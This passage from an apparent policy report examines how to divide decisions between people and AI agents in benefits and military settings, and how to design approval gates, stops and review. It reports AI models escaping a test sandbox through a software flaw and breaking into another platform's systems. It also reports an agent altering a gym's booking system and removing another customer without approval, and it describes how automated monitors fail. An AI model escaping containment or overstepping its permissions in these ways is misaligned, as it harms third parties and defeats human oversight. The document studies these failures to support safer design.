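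Earlier schemes tended to put a whole system on one scale. The best known is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer narrows the choices to a few, suggests one, carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and gives the person a limited time to object before acting. At the highest level, the computer acts without involving anyone.

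A single scale was not enough for air traffic control. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) kept the ten levels for decisions and added separate scales for information and action. It favoured heavy automation of information. For decisions, it recommended high levels of automation only where there is little risk or uncertainty, and elsewhere nothing beyond suggesting a preferred option.

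Parasuraman and his co-authors also proposed a way to check the result. A designer should first ask how a given level of automation affects the person's workload, alertness, skills and grasp of the situation, then consider how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. Designers can easily forget this order when a vendor's presentation begins with accuracy figures.

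Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, another researcher in the field, that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. The four stages are therefore safer to use as a checklist for dividing up work than as a prediction of how well people will do it.

The four stages also leave out an earlier decision, which is what the agent's task should be. *The generative paradox* (2026) includes this decision, as framing, in a finer division of responsibility that continues with initiation, selection, execution, justification, monitoring, and the authority to override and recover. In the benefits case, officials told the agent to find recipients who no longer qualify, so it never looks for people whom the agency underpays, although the same records would reveal them. A named official should choose the goal before anyone scores the steps that follow from it.

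### Scoring each step

The programme then lists the actual steps within each stage and asks four questions about each of them:

- *Severity.* How badly could someone suffer if this step goes wrong and nobody notices?
- *Reversibility.* Could the agency fully undo the effect before it does harm?
- *Time.* How long does a competent person need to judge this step, and is that much time available?
- *Legal or moral judgement.* Does the step involve weighing people's interests, or applying a standard such as "proportionate" or "good cause"?

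*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on whether to delegate it, including its criticality and reversibility. It classes drafting an email as reversible and sending one outside the organisation as irreversible, although one step may immediately follow the other. It also lists verifiability, meaning how easily someone can check the result, which is a good tie-breaker when the four scores leave a step in doubt.

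The words "and nobody notices" in the severity question are important because an unnoticed error can cause harm at a later step. Each step should therefore get the score of the worst outcome that could plausibly follow from it. A database search hurts nobody by itself, so a programme that scores only direct effects will rate every search and summary as harmless and give them all to the agent. Only the last step will get a high score. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, describes the military version of this problem, in which each of an agent's actions can look permissible while the sequence does serious harm.

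The agent can take a step that needs no legal or moral judgement if the possible harm is small or someone will have a real chance to correct an error in time. It can also carry out a decision that a person has already made. A person should decide on any step that needs legal or moral judgement, or that could do grave, irreversible harm. Oktenli similarly lets an agent reposition a sensor by itself but requires a person to authorise a strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

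The remaining steps are shared between people and AI agents, and these are the most likely to cause trouble. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) observes that labels such as "planner" or "critic" may leave decision rights unspecified. Each shared step needs a written rule for who goes first, who can change the result, and whose view prevails if they disagree. For the same reason, the air traffic panel wanted authority to be as unambiguous as possible.

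A shortage of time does not by itself justify giving a step to the agent. If no person can judge the step in the time available, people may be able to set firm limits beforehand or slow the process down. Slowing down is usually possible with a monthly benefit payment but rarely with an incoming missile. If neither is possible, the programme should consider whether to use the agent for that step.

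It also helps to record why a step went to a person. *Human Tool* (2026) gives three reasons for involving someone: the person can do something the AI can't, knows something it doesn't, or holds an authority it lacks. Reasons of capability will expire as models improve, perhaps within months, but reasons of authority will remain, because reading wage records perfectly gives an agent no better claim to decide who loses their income. Members of the public seem to make this distinction. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants made separate judgements about how much work an AI should do and who should hold authority over consequential decisions.

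If a statute or rule of engagement already assigns a step to a person, it stays with that person whatever its score. For other steps, the scores help lawyers, engineers and users focus their arguments on the steps that need them. Two careful people could score the same step differently, and it is better to have that disagreement before the agent goes into service.

### The method applied to the two cases

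The table applies the method to the hypothetical benefits agent and headquarters agent.

| Step | Harm if nobody notices an error | Can people undo it? | Time to judge | Legal or moral judgement | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits: gather records | High | Yes, until the payment stops | Days | Little | Agent, searching records that officials have listed |
| Benefits: analyse them | High | Yes, until the payment stops | Days | Some, such as whether an exception applies | Both: the agent flags conflicts; the caseworker decides whether the records fit this person |
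| Benefits: choose whether to suspend | High | Partly: the agency can repay money but cannot reverse an eviction | Days | Yes | Caseworker |
| Benefits: stop the payment, send the letter | High | Partly | Days | None left | Agent, only after the caseworker decides |
| Headquarters: gather reports | High | Yes, until orders go out, if someone spots the error | Hours | Some, such as which source to trust | Both: the agent searches; the planner checks the facts on which every plan depends |
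| Headquarters: analyse them | High | Yes, until orders go out | Hours | Yes, for expected civilian harm | Both: the agent models supply and timing; staff officers and a lawyer assess civilian harm |
| Headquarters: choose a plan | Very high | Often not, once forces move | Hours, sometimes minutes | Yes | The planner decides which plans go forward; the commander chooses |
| Headquarters: issue orders | Very high | Often not | Minutes to hours | Yes | Commander and staff; the agent has no access |

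The two agents do similar searches, but only the benefits agent can be left to do the gathering alone. Its caseworker sees one person's records at a time and can notice that the wages belong to someone else with the same name. In the headquarters case, the planner cannot find an error that all the plans share, such as the outdated bridge report, by comparing them. The planner therefore has to identify the facts that all the plans assume and check those few at the source.

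Choosing in the headquarters also begins when the agent draws up a shortlist. Showing only a shortlist moves the agent up Sheridan and Verplank's scale, from offering all the alternatives to narrowing them to a few. For the commander to have a real choice, a planner has to be able to reopen the shortlist. The planner should also decide which events prompt the agent to revise its plans, since this agent can start revising them without being asked.

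### Two schemes made for AI

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels according to the role of the user:

1. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A *collaborator* plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its tasks.
3. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An *approver* answers only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
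5. An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a simple one run unattended. This is a useful answer to the claim that better models make human involvement obsolete. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates capping an agent's autonomy for a particular set of tools and setting. Adding a new tool would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it.

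The scheme specifies how a person takes part during a run but not which actions need that person, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. One label for the whole agent is also too coarse for either of the cases in the table. The scheme's definition of a "user" includes other AI agents, so an agent with an "approver" might have no human approver. A government contract that used these levels would have to state explicitly that the user must be human.

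In the proposed test, an evaluator runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement until the agent passes a set threshold. An agent that passes alone is rated level five. This is a useful measure of how much help the agent needs to finish the work, but it doesn't determine which decisions should stay with people. Even if a benefits agent scored perfectly, a person should still decide whether to stop a payment.

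The military scheme comes from *Losing the Loop*, a two-part National Defense University essay by Annett and Giordano (2026). Its levels run from assistive AI, which gathers data and makes recommendations, through advisory AI, supervisory autonomy and conditional autonomy to systems that adapt and direct themselves. For each level, they name a characteristic risk and the human engagement required. The headquarters agent fits the advisory level because it shapes courses of action. An agent at that level may narrow the options before anyone deliberates, so people should question its assumptions. At the supervisory level, they call for structured intervention points and enforced reviews because they consider passive monitoring insufficient.

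This is more helpful than a bare scale, because an officer can see from it what to worry about. But the essay doesn't explain how to decide which level a task should have. Its only guidance is that high-risk situations need deeper human involvement. Some of its claims also lack evidence. In the first part, Annett and Giordano write of "measurable cognitive effects" on people who work with fast, consistent systems, but present no measurements.

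The largest gap is in their definition of meaningful human involvement. The definition requires a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override the system's outputs, either at the point of decision or "through upstream design authority". At their two highest levels, human authority lies mainly in design and policy. A programme could therefore meet the definition even if nobody considered the particular decision that harmed someone.

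### When the agent chooses the evidence

The allocation in the table keeps decisions with people and gives agents much of the searching. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that in lethal operations this arrangement cannot provide the human judgement that policy calls for.

Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, writes about data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture of a battlefield. Older fusion software follows rules that people set in advance, including when to ask a person for help. An agent built on a language model can decide for itself whether it has enough evidence, which sensor to use next and when to bring in a human, a capacity Davidovic calls initiative. For example, if tree shade changed a vehicle's apparent colour last time, the agent might use that record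 to accept a weaker match this time.

The agent also interprets its orders. It turns the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as conditions change. The model has to interpret even a written instruction to consult a human.

Davidovic then proposes, as a modest minimum, that human judgement should form part of an ordinary explanation of why this target was struck and not another. The intention behind the operation and the data that identified the target mostly explain a strike. If an agent has processed both, the officer's approval explains very little. Davidovic concludes that using such agents for data fusion in lethal settings cannot meet the demand for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in the draft text from international talks on autonomous weapons.

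By analogy, a police officer might tell a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the type of gun used in the crime, but leave out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. If the prosecutor then files charges, anyone explaining the wrongful charge would point to what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor filed it.

The analogy is persuasive up to a point, but much depends on whether the prosecutor could have found the video. If one phone call would have turned it up, the failure to make that call is also part of the explanation. Davidovic's conclusion is therefore strongest where the reviewer has no practical way to get the evidence the agent left out, as when an agent sifts hundreds of sensor feeds in minutes. It is much weaker for the benefits agent, because a recipient's records fit on a few screens and the caseworker can telephone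 the recipient. The headquarters agent falls between them, since nobody can reread everything it read but a planner can find out whether a bridge is standing.

The argument also casts doubt on the older advice from air traffic control to automate information heavily and decisions cautiously. A controller can learn what a fixed display filter hides because it hides the same kinds of thing each day. Users cannot learn this about an agent that changes its search as it goes, so the advice applies to agents only with some independent check on the evidence.

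Commanders have always depended on other people's selections. When an intelligence officer reads a thousand reports and briefs the commander on six, the officer has judged which ones matter, and the commander can ask what the others contained and why the officer left them out. Davidovic complains that nobody exercises this judgement when an agent does the selecting. Adding human monitors may not restore it, because people could keep up with such an agent only by using another AI tool. They would then be judging whether the tools work properly rather than whether a target is lawful.

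Davidovic's argument is conceptual and includes no experiment. The use it addresses was also partly speculative when the paper appeared in April 2026. Davidovic knew of no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, the paper's main example of battle-management software, had a language-model agent at its core. Two months after the paper appeared, the Department of War launched Agent Network, which is close to the use Davidovic had in mind.

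### Judgement exercised in advance

People also exercise judgement when they design an agent, test it and give it a task. Davidovic accepts that policy discussions have already extended "human control" to include decisions made before deployment, so this argument has support.

Annett and Giordano make the reply most directly in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026). They agree with Davidovic that final approval comes too late, because software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that the commander's intent should be built into the software from the start. In their model, a weighting function on the agent's behaviour preserves things that should change slowly, such as the mission's objective and policy limits, and strengthens or dampens quick reactions to local conditions. The article gives no worked example of turning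 an order into such weights and reports no tests.

Davidovic answers that human intent can end up too far removed from the result. If neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can explain why the agent acted as it did, then judgement at the design stage has failed.

Each side is right about one kind of instruction. Officers might decide that no plan may send a convoy within 500 metres of a working hospital, and have ordinary code check every plan against a map. Their judgement then determines the result, even if they made it a year earlier and are asleep when the agent runs. If they instead tell the agent to "avoid unnecessary risk to civilians", the agent decides each night what counts as unnecessary. A judgement made in advance should count as human judgement to the extent that the people who made it could foresee how it would apply.

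This favours limits that the agent does not interpret. Oktenli wants a separate mechanism to check permission when the agent tries to act, because an adversary who can mislead a model can also make it bypass its own safeguards. Davidovic recommends keeping language models from interpreting some parts of the control loop. But fixed limits cover only what somebody foresaw. For example, the hospital check would not catch a plan that relies on a broken bridge. Judgement at the design stage can therefore justify giving the agent freedom within certain limits, but somebody still has to judge what it produces within them.

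### Commanding agents like a staff

Commanders already delegate judgement to people they can't watch, and some officers see delegating to agents as an extension of that practice. Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the Pentagon should treat agents as subordinates under mission command. Under this doctrine, a commander states the intent and subordinates decide how to carry it out. In Nichols's proposal, commanders would qualify agents for specific missions, extend trust according to each agent's record, and take responsibility for every risk.

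The White House's June order to update the weapons directive calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Nichols takes the verb as a sign that agents are subordinates, since a tool cannot choose whether to respect anything. One verb is weak evidence for that reading, but the practical proposal does not depend on it.

Comparing agents to a staff is useful because it puts one named person in charge of each group of agents and makes that person responsible for knowing what they can do. It also discourages people from blaming the computer. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that officers will have to learn how agents work, including how to build them.

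But Nichols also identifies the main weakness. A person who receives delegated authority becomes answerable for how they use it. An agent has no career to lose and no guilty mind for a court to examine, so the commander is answerable for everything, including subagents and taskings that no human wrote. Oktenli describes the resulting problem for systems that act faster than people can review: "The commander owns the consequence but never owned the decision."

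An agent's record also predicts its performance less well than a human subordinate's does. Nichols cites tests in which an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, yet twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander could reasonably assume that a major who can plan a campaign can also handle simple tasks, but such assumptions are unsafe with agents. Copies of one model can share a flaw, so many agents may fail in the same way at once.

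Judging agents by results can also be misleading. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, points out that a plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation.

Good staff officers also object to bad orders. Tomašev and his co-authors warn that an agent may be less likely to challenge a request because training has biased it towards pleasing people and following instructions. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They argue that in current AI systems this zone includes nearly everything that does not trigger a safety filter. A commander who relies on an agent to object to a doubtful plan may be relying on an ability that current agents lack.

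How much these weaknesses matter depends on why people wanted human judgement. Davidovic lists four purposes in the literature: safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions. Mission command addresses responsibility well because it names someone who must answer for the result. It helps with safety only if the commander really knows what the agents can do. It does little for dignity if dignity requires a person to consider someone's case before the state harms them. The need for a person to consider the case is also much of the reason to keep the caseworker in the benefits example, however good the agent becomes.

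Nichols tests these ideas at home, with dozens of agents that search for underpriced computer hardware, and concedes that this is very different from combat. The cautious proposal for the Pentagon would give about six officers an agentic unit each for a year, starting with intelligence and cyber work and stopping short of kinetic force. Each unit would have ten people, including a lawyer to set boundaries before missions, an officer to certify the agents and five non-commissioned officers to turn the commander's intent into standards.

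## Placing the points where a person can approve, change or stop the work

Once a programme has decided which judgements stay with people, it has to give those people intervention points, which are moments in an agent's work when a person can approve, change, pause, stop or undo that work. The table lists eight in the order they occur. The times are rough estimates for agents like the two hypothetical ones.

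| Intervention point | What the person can change | Time it takes | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and limits | What the agent is for and what it must never do | Hours or days, once | The agent meets its target while complaints rise |
| Granting permissions | Which data and tools the agent can reach, and for how long | Hours, and again for each new tool | The agent holds access it has not used for weeks |
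| Approving the plan | The sources, methods and order of the work | Minutes per task | Reviewers accept every plan, or the agent departs from the accepted one |
| Answering the agent's questions | A fact or preference the agent lacks | A minute or two, plus the agent's wait | The agent never asks, or asks what the file already answers |
| Approving an irreversible step | Whether one action happens | Minutes per action | Approvals arrive faster than anyone could read the requests |
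| Pausing or stopping | Whether the rest of the run happens | Seconds, if someone is watching | New actions appear in the log after the stop |
| Undoing | The effects of actions already taken | Minutes for a file, weeks for a benefit payment | Restored records do not match the originals |
| Reviewing afterwards | The next run | Hours a week | The same fault turns up in review after review |

Correcting a mistake usually takes less work at the earlier points. An official can correct the benefits agent's instructions in an afternoon, but if nobody notices an error in them for a month, caseworkers may spend weeks tracing the people affected.

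### Setting the goal and granting permissions

An agent can reach its goal in a way that nobody wanted. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates because they require restarts. This example comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published in May 2026 with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The guidance recommends narrow objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. For the benefits agent, such a rule might forbid treating a missing wage record as evidence of a job.

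Permissions limit what the agent can do, whatever it concludes. In another of the guidance's examples, an organisation gives a software-patching agent broad permission to change files. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Narrow permissions do not make up for a vague goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, points out that an agent can respect every permission boundary and still exceed the scope of its task. For example, the benefits agent needs access to wage records, but it could also use that access to look into a recipient's relatives.

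*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways of granting permission in an experiment covering 18 actions by an assistant over one simulated day. Some participants allow or deny each action. Others have an assistant that handles whatever it judges to fit the request and asks when it is unsure. The rest write standing rules beforehand. The advantage of standing rules for a government programme is that officials settle a question once and an auditor can read the answer.

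Busy people write standing rules too broadly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), as of June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had created rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. An agency can avoid this by not letting the person interrupted by the prompts write the rules.

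### Approving the plan

Many agents can show a plan before they start, and a person can then edit it while changes are still easy to make. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well this works by having 248 people oversee a simulated assistant through six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. About half could edit the assistant's plan before it ran. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action as it came up. Three of the six original plans had flaws.

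Editing clearly helped with only one flawed plan. In a currency task, the assistant had put two transactions into one step and would have carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. Editing also damaged good plans. In a task about setting alarms, the groups that left a correct plan alone succeeded 95% and 89% of the time, compared with 75% and 82% for the groups that could edit it.

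Checking each action helped more in a trip-planning task, where the plan was sound but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%.

The most worrying result is that only 3% to 21% of the people who could not edit a flawed plan distrusted it, depending on the plan. Being able to edit did not make people's trust more accurate, and it added to their mental load and frustration. The participants were online workers with little at stake, and the assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time. A caseworker would know the subject better, and a current model would write better plans. But the flawed plans misled people because they looked plausible, and flawed plans from newer models are unlikely to look less so.

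*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that shows its plan as a list of plain-language steps and waits for the user to accept it. If the agent has to change the plan, it asks the user to accept the new one. Twelve people used the prototype for an hour each. They often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Many found that the agent followed the plan faithfully, but others complained that it ignored their changes.

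Anthropic found that, in everyday use, its users reject 39% of the plans that the coding agent presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. However, a rejection may mean only that the user wanted something else. Together, the three sources suggest that plan approval is a good way for people to say what they want but a poor way for them to find mistakes.

A planner overseeing the headquarters agent could therefore use the plan to set requirements, such as a report from the last 24 hours for every bridge on a supply route. The plan would not reveal the outdated bridge report, because the agent has not read it yet.

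### Answering the agent's questions

An agent can gain a lot by stopping to ask a person a question, and this takes very little of the person's time. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 tasks that called for web searches, file handling and calculation, using a second AI model to simulate the user. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had extra information about each task, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Some of the gain did not come from these requests, because the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

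Mozannar and colleagues instructed their agent to interrupt people as little as possible, and only after other ways of finishing the work had failed. They arrived at that wording by trial and error because they had no independent measure of when an interruption is worthwhile. Several of their participants wanted more questions at the start, and two wanted them all in one batch.

Deployed agents now stop to ask their users questions quite often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which the coding agent paused to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it.

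An agent's questions are useful as long as it can tell when it is unsure. The supply subagent in the headquarters case has a report that the bridge is open and no reason to ask about it. In the benefits case, two people with the same name and date of birth look like one person with two jobs. Questions from the agent can add to the approvals that people require, but not replace them.

### Approving an irreversible step

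Magentic-UI sorts actions by whether they can be reversed. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, sometimes or never irreversible. The agent must get approval to upload a file, which is always irreversible, but it can scroll a page without asking. Clicking a button is sometimes irreversible, so a separate AI model checks each click and decides whether to ask for approval. Study participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half of them thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket.

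The benefits agent can search listed records without approval but always needs approval to stop a payment. Adding a note to someone's file belongs in the uncertain class, because another official may act on the note.

Approvals fail mainly because people approve out of habit. Anthropic's users approve 97% of requests to take a single action, but most of those requests are harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't show that people approve without reading. To test whether they read the requests, the company had an outside vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate AI model that can block actions caught 89% of the same commands.

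The human testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. A person who approves by habit therefore adds almost no protection beyond an automated check, even when that check makes mistakes.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little reason to care what happened to it. A caseworker deciding about one person's income may well read more carefully, though how many decisions a caseworker can make before attention slips depends on workload. But user review also fails in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

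Automated checks have a different weakness, which is that they can misclassify what a user has agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Working out what someone has consented to is close to the legal and moral judgement that a programme reserves for people, so it makes sense to let an automated check block actions but never approve one reserved for people. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live software systems.

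### Pausing and stopping

As people gain experience with agents, they tend to stop approving each action and start watching instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from the same Anthropic study, that new users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By roughly their 750th session, they do so in more than 40%. Over the same period, they go from interrupting 5% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work) to interrupting 9%.

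Each user is moving from in the loop to on the loop without anyone having authorised the change. This may be sensible for code that a programmer can restore. In the benefits case, a caseworker would be trying to halt suspensions that had already begun.

Watching is also tedious. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". A programme can reduce the need to watch by having the agent pause automatically at certain signs. One possible sign is a long running time. On one set of web tasks, the prototype took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed, so a run that takes twice as long as usual could prompt someone to look.

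Repeated refusals are another sign. After a refusal, agents generally look for a different route to the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that this can feel like overreach when the person objected to the purpose of the action. Anthropic's system hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

A reviewer who can only answer yes or no also can't explain a refusal. Several Magentic-UI participants asked for a third choice. For the benefits agent, a reviewer could refuse the suspension, refuse it and close the case, or refuse it and stop every case that relies on the same employer's data.

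### Undoing the work and reviewing it afterwards

An agency can undo an agent's action only if it controls what the action changed. Staff can restore a deleted file from a copy, but they cannot recall a letter that the recipient has read. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the action.

The Magentic-UI participants also wanted to go back to a finished step, correct it and run the work again from there. That would suit the headquarters agent, because a planner who discovers that the bridge is down could correct that one fact and have the agent redo everything that depended on it. The agent can do this only if the system has recorded which sources each result depends on.

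A review of finished work is the last chance to find a fault before the agent repeats it, but people review in very different ways. In the Magentic-UI study, one participant read the code and every screenshot, while another glanced at results as they appeared. A third noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from somewhere other than the official website and decided to trust it anyway. An agency should therefore specify which runs staff must review and how.

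Reviewing and undoing an agent's work depend on records the agent cannot alter. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that organisations deny agents write access to logs and hold any request to delete a log until a person approves it.

### Conditions for a working gate

A gate is the mechanism that holds an action until someone approves it. Several technical conditions determine whether it really does so.

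The approval step has to be enforced outside the agent, because the model may misinterpret or lose track of an instruction such as "ask before you stop a payment". In a working design, the agent cannot stop payments itself. It sends a request to a separate program, and only that program can reach the payment system. Anthropic's automated check applies the same principle. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so they cannot affect its decision.

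A barrier outside the agent can still fail. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate described an OpenAI test in which AI models were meant to solve a cyber security benchmark in a closed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI was running, used it to reach the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use, to look for the solution. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off for the test, and few government agents will have comparable skills or instructions, but engineers should still build the gate assuming that the agent may attack it.

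An approval should cover one exact action, not later actions that look similar. A request for a suspension should identify the person, the amount, the date and the evidence, and the approval should lapse if any of these changes. Otherwise the agent can act on something the reviewer never saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking command to run a setup script. A user who approves the command approves all the code in the script, whether or not they have read it.

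However, exact approvals encourage people to judge actions one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports that a step that is harmless by itself can complete a sequence the rules forbid. The gate therefore also needs limits on totals, such as the number of suspensions in one night.

An unanswered request for approval must be treated as refused. If the caseworker is ill, the request should expire and the payment should continue. When Anthropic's system runs with nobody to ask, it ends the process after repeated blocks. This rule is harder to apply where doing nothing is also dangerous, such as when an agent finds an intruder in a military network at night. In such cases, officials should decide beforehand what limited action the agent may take if nobody answers, such as disconnecting one computer, and for how long.

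Permissions should be narrow and expire. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that organisations can already issue narrow digital credentials that only a particular service will accept. Approving a suspension could release a credential that works only for that suspension and expires after ten minutes. The system should also check permission for every action. In one of the Five Eyes examples, a system checks permission only at start-up, and an attacker later exploits the outdated result.

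Finally, a stop has to leave the work in a safe state. If someone halts the benefits agent between stopping a payment and sending the letter, the recipient loses the money and gets no explanation. Engineers can prevent this by making the two actions succeed or fail together. A stop should also reach every subagent, cancel queued actions, revoke the agent's credentials, and show the person what the agent has already done.

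### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

Six agencies wrote the May guidance: the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They group the risks of AI agents into five categories:

- *Privilege.* The agent has more access than its work requires, so one compromised tool can give an attacker all of it.
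- *Design and configuration.* The organisation sets the system up insecurely, for example by failing to separate one agent's environment from another's.
- *Behaviour.* The agent takes shortcuts, misleads people, acts unpredictably or follows an attacker's instructions.
- *Structure.* Errors spread through connected agents and tools, as when one agent invents a fact and others build on it.
- *Accountability.* Nobody can work out which agent, or which design choice, caused a result.

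Under the guidance, system designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent. They should sort actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility. No agent should carry out a high-impact action without prior approval. Examples of actions for human review include resetting systems, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records.

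The Five Eyes advice is stricter than M-25-21, because it does not leave room for the benefits agent to stop payments by itself. It is also hard to reconcile with products in which an AI model decides whether to ask a person for approval. Designers can use such a model for minor actions and still follow the advice, as long as they have fixed the list of high-impact actions themselves.

The agencies' broadest recommendation is that organisations use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They want organisations to start there, expand gradually, and put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and testing methods mature.

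### The gym-booking case of August 2026

Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task to give an agent. On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system without approval so it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate published a notice about the case, saying that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

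On the user's side, nobody had to approve the irreversible step. A rule requiring the agent to ask before changing anything that belongs to someone else would have paused the removal. A clearer limit on the goal, such as booking only within the gym's rules, might have prevented the problem earlier.

Asking the user might not have protected the other customer, though, because the user stood to gain from the removal. The gym's system also needed its own check to stop one customer from altering another's place. The directorate's notice does not explain how the agent made the removal, but it advises organisations with online services to authenticate users properly and scan their software for weaknesses. A government agency is often in the gym's position, since other people's agents will fill in its forms and use its booking systems.

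The case also shows a limit of the low-risk advice. The task was low-risk but included an action that was not. An organisation that assesses only the risk of whole tasks would have allowed that action.

### Setting the advice against defence use

The May guidance opens by noting that agents already work in defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". A few paragraphs later, it recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks. The National Security Agency co-wrote the guidance and is part of the Department of War, which launched Agent Network in June.

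Agent Network's data are clearly sensitive and an error in its options could go unnoticed, so having a commander make the decision does not make it low-risk or reconcile its use with the guidance. A better defence is that the guidance is general advice to organisations, and that armed forces accept some risks because delay is also risky. For example, a staff that takes a day longer to plan may lose the port it is trying to keep open.

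That defence allows a programme to depart from the advice, but the reasons for the advice still apply. A programme that goes beyond low-risk work could reasonably have a named official record why, and could follow the guidance's stricter controls for high-stakes actions, which combine human approval with agreement between several agents. In its July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, and neither a deadline nor a user count is evidence that they have.

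Most research on intervention points concerns agents that write code, browse the web or manage files, and the usual remedy is to hold the dangerous action. The headquarters agent has no such action to hold because it cannot issue orders. The harm comes from what it puts in front of the commander, so the approval point belongs where a draft leaves the planning staff. The agent could write any number of courses of action, but none would reach the commander until a planner had checked the facts common to them all and released them by name.

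## Showing the reviewer what is needed to judge

Whoever releases a plan or approves a suspension needs a screen that supports that judgement, but the weapons directive's interface rules largely leave open what it should show. To judge a proposal, a reviewer has to know what the agent proposes, what evidence supports it, how sure anyone can be, what the agent ruled out, and what happens if the proposal is wrong. Someone returning to a case also needs to know what has changed. For each of these questions, the table shows what a designer can put on a screen, with invented details for the two hypothetical agents.

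| Question | What the screen shows | Benefits agent | Headquarters agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it propose? | The exact action, with amounts and dates | Stop a $640 monthly payment from 1 December | Send fuel to the port by the northern road on day two |
| On what evidence? | Each source and its age, with observations marked apart from inferences | Observed: an employer's wage report. Inferred: that it concerns this recipient | Observed: a truck crossed the bridge nine days ago. Inferred: that the bridge is open today |
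| How sure can anyone be? | The weakest link, and the record of similar proposals | The match rests on a name and a date of birth | Nobody has reported on the bridge since heavy rain |
| What did it rule out? | Rejected options, conflicting evidence and searches that found nothing | Asking the employer before stopping the payment | A southern road, rejected as six hours slower |
| What if it is wrong? | Predicted effects, who bears them and how long a correction takes | The recipient misses the rent | The port runs short of fuel on day four |
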